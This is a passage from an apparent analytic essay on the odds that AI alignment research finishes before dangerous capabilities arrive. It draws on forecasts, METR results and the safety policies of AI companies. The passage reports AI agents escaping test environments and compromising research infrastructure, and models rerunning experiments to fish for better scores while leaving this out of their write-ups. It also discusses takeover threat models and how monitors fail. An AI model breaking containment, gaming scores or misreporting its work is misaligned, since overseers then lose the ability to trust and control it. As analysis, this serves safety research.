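- *s_A* and *s_C* are the spreads, meaning the standard deviations of the logarithms. A spread of 0.6 gives about a two-thirds chance that the true time is within a factor of 1.8 of the median. For a median of 4 years, that is between 2.2 and 7.3 years.
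- *ρ* is the correlation between the two logarithms. It is 0 if the dates are independent and 1 if they move in step.
- The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between the logarithms.
- Φ is the normal distribution function, which turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. Zero gives 50%, one gives 84% and minus one gives 16%.

Suppose the medians are 4 years for alignment and 6 for dangerous capabilities, the spreads are 0.6 each, and the dates are independent. These inputs are illustrative, not estimates. The numerator is ln 6 − ln 4 = 0.405, and the denominator is √(0.36 + 0.36) = 0.849. Their ratio is 0.48, so the chance that alignment comes first is Φ(0.48), or about 68%. Alignment therefore comes too late about one time in three, even though its median date is two years earlier.

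If alignment takes twice as long as forecast, which is within the range that past programs support, the median becomes 8 years and the chance that it comes before dangerous capabilities falls to 37%. If there is also a 30% chance that alignment never arrives, that 37% must be multiplied by 0.7, which gives about 26%.

| Median for alignment | Median for dangerous capabilities | Chance that alignment never arrives | Alignment first, independent dates | Alignment first, correlation of 0.5 |
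|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 6 years | 0% | 68% | 75% |
| 8 years | 6 years | 0% | 37% | 32% |
| 8 years | 6 years | 30% | 26% | 22% |
| 8 years | 3 years | 0% | 12% | 5% |

Correlation between the two dates makes whichever is expected first more likely to come first. When the same cause speeds up or delays both, one is less likely to be early while the other is late. Wider spreads have the opposite effect, moving every probability towards 50%. With spreads of 0.8 instead of 0.6 and independent dates, the 68% becomes 64% and the 12% becomes 19%.

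The most obvious common cause is AI itself, since an automated AI researcher could also work on alignment. If AI made both kinds of research twice as fast from today, the median for alignment would fall from 8 years to 4 and the median for capabilities from 6 to 3, and alignment's chance of coming first would stay the same. But AI may not help both equally. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment research requires a lot of this kind of judgement. If AI doubled the speed of capabilities research but made alignment research only 25% faster, the medians would be 6.4 years for alignment and 3 for capabilities, and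 alignment's chance of coming first would fall from 37% to 19%, assuming the two dates are independent.

### Forecasts of dangerous capabilities

METR's best-known measure of progress is a model's time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put it at up to 27 hours for public models and found it was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). At that pace, it would grow tenfold in a year, reaching about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

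This trend alone can't date T_C, because nobody knows what time horizon would be dangerous. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling time moved by less than 10%. With a doubling every 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error in the horizons would shift the date when the trend reaches any given horizon by only about four months.

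The discrepancy is much larger between the trend and AI's performance in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that the task lengths estimated from METR's measure were 33 times those that AI handled with 80% success inside OpenAI, and 41 times those inside Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if AI is improving as fast at everyday work as on the tests, the forecast dates would be only a year and a half later. But Naam found that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October. If it keeps growing, the delay will be longer and can't be calculated from the tests.

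The most direct evidence that AI is speeding up its own development comes from Anthropic. After three months inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also very unsure how to interpret what they had seen.

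The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts mainly because of this report. In August its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November all its forecasters thought this would probably happen during 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would follow before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even the fastest version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they now inferred from METR's figures. They were right to revise a model that had done so badly, but they based a large revision on one heavily redacted report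 and could easily have to revise their forecasts again.

Other people also came to expect powerful AI sooner. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down.

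Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical, with a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. Fast forecasts usually assume that AI systems will find ever more efficient ways to use a fixed amount of computing power, and that each improvement will speed up the next. Erdil thinks there isn't enough evidence that this loop would continue for long. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave the loop a 10% to 20% chance of happening in the next three years and Kokotajlo put it above 50%, but both agreed that the chance was high enough to need a serious plan.

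The slowest of these forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which answered in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming this happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters put it at 2047.

The panel's answers give a spread of about 0.8 for the model. Counting from 2026, the quartiles are 13 and 39 years, and their logarithms differ by ln 3, or 1.10. The quartiles of a normal distribution are 1.35 standard deviations apart, so the standard deviation is 1.10/1.35, or about 0.8. The illustrative 0.6 is therefore narrower than the experts thought reasonable.

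The panel's date is probably too late to serve as T_C. The panel defined AGI as a system that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An AI system might be able to take over a data centre long before it outperformed most family lawyers. The panel also answered before METR's November findings.

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune describes as a system that could set its own research questions. When Sam Altman announced the date, he added, "We may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

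The table below shows how soon alignment would have to arrive under some of these forecasts. If both spreads are 0.6 and the dates are independent, alignment has a 90% chance of coming first only if the median time to alignment is about a third of the median time to dangerous capabilities. The 2033 forecast comes from a survey of AI safety leaders, described below.

| Who made the forecast | Event, standing in for dangerous capabilities | Median date | Median time to alignment that would give it a 90% chance of coming first |
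|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers better than the best human team | 2027 | 4 months at most |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI able to automate over 90% of jobs | 2033 | About 2 years |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 | About 4½ years |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 | About 8 years |

Most of the fast forecasts assume that nobody slows down on purpose. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI did pause one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke out of their test environment. In August it restricted work on its Astra model, and the computing power used for Astra-class experiments fell by 59% in a week. But OpenAI reports that other models used about 85% of the freed computing power. Restricting a single model may therefore delay T_C by less than the 59% drop suggests.

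### Estimates of when alignment will be solved

Far fewer people have tried to date T_A. In the summer of 2022, fourteen people met in London to discuss the future of AI safety and drew their AGI forecasts on a whiteboard. They then tried to do the same for alignment, but very few had thought about when it would be solved. The few who gave dates ended up at 2037.

A calculation that its writers called optimistic used that date to put the chance of solving alignment before AGI at about 59%. For illustration, it assumed a bell curve centred on 2037 with a standard deviation of ten years. That curve gives a 7% chance that somebody had already solved alignment before the meeting, a kind of result that a lognormal distribution avoids. The larger problem is that the 2037 date came from a handful of people on one afternoon, not from a study of how long similar research takes.

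It would also be hard to write a forecasting question about T_A whose resolution everyone would accept. The same group suggested asking fifteen recognised experts how confident they are that a proposed solution would make advanced AI good for humanity, and requiring their average confidence to pass a threshold such as 85%. That would at least produce an answer, though the answer could depend on who was on the panel.

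The 2033 date came from 59 safety leaders who attended a summit on existential risk and answered in February 2026. They were not asked when alignment would be solved, and the closest question was about the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25%, with a range from 5% to 95%. This does not imply a 75% chance that alignment comes first, because the question also covered other dangers, and humanity could survive without alignment if governments stopped AI development or an untrustworthy system happened to do no harm. The organisers had invited people who already took these risks seriously, but those people still disagreed about whether automated alignment research was a real strategy or just a hope.

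If MIRI's researchers are right, alignment has almost no chance of being ready soon. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI this decade. It doesn't give a date by which building such AI would be safe.

Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving. He put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at around 10%, and significantly higher if developers go at full speed. He gave superintelligence a one in three chance in that case, so he seems to think that a superintelligence built that quickly would take over at least 30% of the time, and probably a good deal more.

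More time may help less than the illustrative model suggests. In the model, adding three years to the median for dangerous capabilities raises alignment's chance of coming first from 12% to 37%. But one forecaster, writing before 2025, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 60% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030 and at 45% if it arrived after 2060, a drop of only 15 percentage points for at least 30 more years of research. The forecaster apparently thought the outcome depended more on how hard alignment is than on how long people have to work on it. Raising the model's probability that alignment never arrives would capture part of this view, because extra time doesn't reduce that probability.

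T_A also depends on how capable the system is. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic's Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about future ones. By his account, alignment good enough for the models of 2025 had more or less arrived. The plans discussed here need alignment good enough for the first system with dangerous capabilities, and if that system is much more capable than expected, T_A moves later as well.

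### Which way do the corrections point?

The record of research programs is a reason to expect alignment later than its advocates say. Outside forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress since 2021, so dangerous capabilities may also come earlier than they predict. Each correction lowers the chance that alignment comes first, and together they reduce it from 68% to 12% in an illustrative calculation. But the two corrections aren't equally trustworthy, and neither should be applied mechanically.

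Forecasts of when alignment will be solved should probably be moved later, because research programs that publicly set a date have usually missed it. How much later is much less certain, especially if alignment is more like basic research than engineering. Doubling a target like OpenAI's four years makes sense, but a forecast of 2037 from someone who has considered past delays already makes some allowance for them, so it needs less adjustment.

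For dangerous capabilities, I would trust moving forecasts earlier to correct for people's tendency to underestimate AI mainly over the next year or two. The forecasts that proved too slow were mostly about near-term test scores, and nobody has yet been able to score a long series of forecasts about AI that can do serious harm. Forecasters have also learned from their mistakes, so applying this correction to the AI Futures Project's November forecast would correct it a second time.

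Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how quickly the appropriate correction can change. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called the forecast much too conservative. By November METR's figure was 27 hours. METR had switched to harder tasks by then, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the original forecast no longer looks far off. *AI 2027* erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred in 2025. The AI Futures Project calculated that if progress continued at the 2025 pace, the scenario's final rapid advance to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029, instead of during 2027.

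A good objection to correcting the two dates in opposite directions is that AI companies are running ambitious research programs too, so their targets may also slip. OpenAI allowed 29 months for its automated researcher, and an overrun factor of 1.5 to 3 would move the target date from March 2028 to between mid-2029 and early 2033. In the model, doubling both medians gives 8 years for alignment and 12 for dangerous capabilities, and the chance that alignment comes first goes back to 68%.

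This objection is right about any one company's target, but T_C depends on whichever company succeeds first. If five companies each have a median of 6 years, with a spread of 0.6 and independent dates, the median for the first success is only about 3 years. Real companies copy one another and use the same chips, so their dates are correlated and the true effect is smaller. Several teams work on alignment too, and the first to succeed could share its methods. But those methods would have to work on the leading company's system, and that company would have to use them in time.

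## Do the base rates apply to alignment, and how should plans use them?

The argument for judging alignment research by the record of other programs has four steps:

1. Ambitious research programs that set a date usually deliver late or never.
2. Alignment research is an ambitious research program.
3. A plan that relies on alignment research fails if the research is late, because dangerous capabilities will arrive anyway.
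4. So the plan should not rely on the date the researchers give.

This conclusion allows that alignment research might still succeed, and even succeed on time. The argument also doesn't depend on an exact base rate. If 20% of such programs deliver on time, and something special about alignment triples its chance to 60%, a plan that depends on the date will still fail 40% of the time. A critic therefore has to show that alignment research is different enough to make that risk acceptable. Critics have a serious reply to each of the first three steps of the argument.

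### If AI does the research, does history still count?

Missile engineers and cancer researchers worked at human speed, so the durations of their programs may not carry over if AI systems do most of the alignment research. The best evidence for this is the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 after months of work with the company's AI model Claude. Mathematicians used to settle famous conjectures at a rate of about 1% a year, so a forecaster using that rate would have given a proof that year about a 1% chance.

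There was no paper to read. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, so Alpöge released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Volunteers certified it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

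1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The code proves that exact statement and not a slightly different one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, and two of these come with their own proofs that they cannot accept a false one.

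Nobody had to understand the proof or trust Claude.

Alignment research has no equivalent of the first check. Mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis means, but nobody has formally stated what it means for an AI system to share its developers' aims, so a proof checker would have nothing to compare a result with. Researchers could prove narrower claims, for instance that a program can't send data out of its container, and AI may make such proofs much easier to produce. These proofs would help contain a system, but they wouldn't show how it would behave once people gave it real power.

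Much of alignment research consists of experiments, so tests of AI systems on experimental work are more relevant than tests on mathematics. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. The models and experts chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem, with an uncertainty range of 1.15 to 4.37. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only about every 15 months.

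Epoch AI published less favorable results the same month. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked two models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 GPU hours. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's write-up left out its own reruns. Owen and Bye concluded that people would have to check all of an AI researcher's work carefully, which removes much of the benefit of using one.

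A later model, Claude Fable 5.1, took both tests. On TasteVal, it was about 1.7 times as efficient as the best experts, though the margin of error includes no advantage. In Epoch AI's test, it tried to reproduce the human method, which it had probably seen during training, but gave up after several failed experiments. So a model can match experts at improving a score step by step and still struggle to carry out a new idea. Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen problems for their quick feedback and easily verified answers. In a separate study of open-ended research, AI as Normal Technology also found that agents lacked creativity and judgement.

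Anthropic has tested AI on alignment research. The task was to train a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher, which imitates people supervising an AI system smarter than they are. A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means the student reaches its full ability. Two human researchers scored 0.23 after seven days. According to Anthropic, a group of Claude agents scored 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents' method worked very well on the models they practised on, but The Decoder reported that the gains vanished on a production model.

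AI agents have done better at fixing familiar faults in models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that reliably improved models' scores on public safety tests, which cover problems such as deception and flattery. Forecasts based on how long research took human researchers are probably too pessimistic for this work. But this work suits AI because the tests already exist, and Anthropic still calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging".

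The alignment work that is hardest to automate has no clear test, and people tend to misjudge it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI mistakes in such work could be harder to catch than human ones, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training an AI system to satisfy reviewers removes only the mistakes they notice. Some of the AI's arguments may also be too difficult for people to evaluate.

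AI systems with similar training also tend to make similar mistakes, so one may be a poor check on another. TasteVal relied partly on such a check. Its cheating detector was built on Opus 5.5 and flagged none of Opus 5.5's final submissions. That may well have been correct, but a person confirmed only the cases the detector flagged.

A few missed mistakes can ruin a safety assessment that depends on many results. Suppose AI researchers produce 100 results, of which 10 are wrong. If reviewers catch eight of the errors, they accept 92 results, including two wrong ones. If an assessment relies on 20 of the accepted results, chosen at random, the chance that all 20 are right is

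$$\frac{72}{92} \times \frac{71}{91} \approx 61\%$$

If the reviewers catch only four errors, the chance falls to about 24%. The assessment would look equally complete either way.

Automation could therefore replace programs that finish late with programs that finish on time but get wrong results. That would be worse for anyone relying on them, because a delay at least gives them some warning. Work that a benchmark or proof checker can score can reasonably be expected to take less time. For other work, faster AI is a weak reason to disregard the base rates, especially since it also speeds up capabilities research.

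### Is alignment a series of engineering steps?

Another reply is that alignment doesn't need a single breakthrough, because developers make each model a little more capable, find what goes wrong and fix it before moving on. On this view, alignment should be compared with less ambitious projects, not moonshots. The less ambitious Cold War weapons, for example, cost only about 1.3 times their early estimates.

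OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an example of this process. In limited internal use, a model trained for very long tasks failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single actions, and then restored limited access.

This is good evidence that developers can learn from mistakes, but the lesson came too late to prevent the next mistake. OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026, the same day it shut down part of its training system because it had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

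Small steps also have to keep pace with the models. Suppose a company builds a more capable model every six months and expects to need four months to fix the new faults in each. With an overrun factor of 1.3, the work takes just over five months and the safety team keeps up. With a factor of 2, it takes eight months, and the team falls another two months behind with each model. After three models the team is six months behind, which is a full generation, although no single delay looked alarming.

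Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make a more fundamental argument against relying on feedback. Developers can correct a system's faults only while the system is too weak to stop them. At some point they will build one that could take control, and their methods will have to work on it the first time. All the earlier feedback will have come from systems that never had that opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't bring back for repairs.

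One answer is that the last safe system and the first dangerous one may be almost identical. If developers move slowly enough, what they learned from the safe system should mostly apply to the dangerous one. Another is that an untrustworthy system would probably make clumsy attempts before it could succeed. The incidents of summer 2026 partly support this, since agents at both OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in the real world and both companies had time to respond.

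But those agents don't seem to have been hiding a long-term plan. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, thought OpenAI's agents were chasing a high score, not following a longer-term scheme. Anthropic's model kept believing it was in a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. Yudkowsky and Soares are more worried about a system that behaves well until it is strong enough to win. Such a system would make no clumsy attempts for developers to learn from.

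First attempts in engineering can succeed. Most of NASA's major projects have, though they were mainly spacecraft of familiar kinds. The first-of-a-kind chemical plants that RAND studied are a closer comparison to alignment. Many of them fell short of their production goals at first, but their owners could keep adjusting them. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, AI developers won't have that option. The difference between the last safe system and the first dangerous one depends largely on how fast companies move, which they can partly control.

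### Can developers wait until alignment is ready?

Companies decide what to train, so if alignment research takes six years instead of four, they could wait two more years. The third step in the argument leaves out this choice, as if dangerous capabilities would arrive whatever companies decided.

OpenAI paused training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, which showed that a company can stop, at least briefly. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August its largest planned run of the same kind of training was still on hold while the company gathered more evidence that the model was aligned. OpenAI said securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays".

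A few days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Within about two weeks, Anthropic disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks because of incidents in July.

These pauses were expensive, but the companies made them in response to incidents that had already happened. Each company chose how long to stop and could start again when it liked. Two weeks is only about 2% of the two-year wait in the example above. OpenAI's own figures also showed that most of the computing power freed by restricting one model can go to other models.

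In February 2026 Anthropic loosened the commitment to pause in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which dates from 2023 and ties safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic had originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. In the new version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic sets out safety standards for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

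Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its models had come close to the thresholds, but it couldn't tell from tests whether they had crossed them. Governments had been slower to act than it had hoped, and one company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards on its own. Anthropic also feared that if only careful companies stopped, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor reported that one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". According to the critical essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely considered the change a broken commitment.

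Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises in two situations to delay a highly capable model until it has adequate safeguards. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The other is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. Neither applies in a close race with even one careless rival.

Anthropic's worry about careless rivals is reasonable, but every company can say the same about the others, and if they all act on it, nobody stops. Many employees seem to see this. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan reports that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and that both companies endorsed the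 letter.

So dangerous capabilities do arrive partly by choice, but several companies make that choice separately, and none can make it for the others. Anthropic's summer pause shows that a company may stop without having promised to, but someone relying on Anthropic in June couldn't have known that it would. A plan can work despite a late alignment program only if it includes a way of stopping that other people can count on.

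### What would a realistic plan contain?

A realistic plan would treat the alignment team's date as a target and settle in advance what happens if the team misses it. It would start with dated milestones and let outsiders judge whether the team has met them. For example, a company might need a reliable way to detect hidden misbehaviour by January 2029. Outside testers could secretly plant 50 faults in a model, and the company could aim to have a method that finds at least 45 of them by January 2028. The testers would agree on the criterion beforehand, so the company couldn't define success for itself the way OpenAI did with its research intern.

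The team and an outside group would each record a probability for every milestone, and these would soon become informative. Suppose the team gives each milestone an 80% chance, while the record of other programs suggests 20%, and a funder starts out thinking that the two figures are equally likely to be right. If the team is right about itself, the chance of missing the first two milestones is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If it is an ordinary program, the chance is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. After two misses, the probability that it is an ordinary program is

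$$\frac{0.64}{0.64 + 0.04} \approx 94\%$$

Two successes would be equally strong evidence in the team's favour if the milestones are independent. Related milestones would give the funder less evidence. Even so, base rates matter most at the start, and if a team keeps meeting its milestones, its record should soon outweigh them.

The plan would also commit the company to giving the team a published amount of computing power each quarter, since OpenAI's promise of 20% had no schedule and proved impossible to check. Nobody could then blame a missed milestone on a shortage of computing power that the company had quietly created.

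A missed milestone would stop the company from training more capable models until the team met it. This deals with one of Anthropic's problems, which is that experts may disagree for months about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. Everyone can see whether the team has found the testers' 50 faults by the agreed date. The rule would have to cover total computing power, or the company could move the work to models outside the restriction. The company could use the freed computing power for alignment research.

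Such a rule would not solve the problem of rivals, which would require an agreement or law that binds all the companies and a way for outsiders to verify that training has stopped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Nolan also quotes Anthropic as wanting a lawful and verifiable mechanism as soon as possible.

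Finally, the plan needs a fallback in case the research never succeeds. The company could keep using models it has already been able to check, and run stronger ones only in isolation and under constant monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, which is substantial but manageable. If the system raises its most serious alert and staff can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the work. But monitoring is becoming less reliable as models change, so the company should be ready to shut the stronger models down.

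Published plans from 2026 contain parts of this:

| Feature | Anthropic's policy, February 2026 | OpenAI's statements, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dated milestones | Public safety goals, but the policy doesn't require dates | March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, no date for aligning it |
| Outside judges | Outside review of some risk reports, but Anthropic grades its own goals | OpenAI measures its own progress |
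| Recorded probabilities | Not required | None given |
| Resources fixed in advance | No amount given | No amount given for alignment research |
| Condition for stopping | Delay if clearly ahead, or if all rivals have contained the risk | Slow or stop if OpenAI finds the risk unacceptable |
| Fallback | Monitoring and security, with public reports on the remaining risk | Isolation and monitoring, with some work paused |

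Anthropic's policy gives outsiders the largest role. Reviewers with no financial interest in the company would see a nearly complete version of its risk report and publish their criticisms. Anthropic must arrange this review only if the public version omits important information and the report covers a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Anthropic may soon have such a model, given METR's October estimate of how fast the company was already progressing.

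Anthropic also says it will try not to weaken its goals just because it can't meet them, which would address a common way that programs hide missed goals. But it can still change the policy, and it issued three more versions by the end of May.

OpenAI's promise to stop depends on its own judgement of what is unacceptable. It supports a legal requirement for companies to report publicly on how far they have automated AI research, which would help outsiders judge the pace. But OpenAI has given the public a date for the automated researcher and no date for knowing how to align it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the safety work is late.

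In 2025 Anthropic had two of the most important parts of a realistic plan: Amodei's 2027 goal for interpretability and its commitment to pause, which was still in place. But it had not connected them, so missing the 2027 goal would not have triggered a pause.
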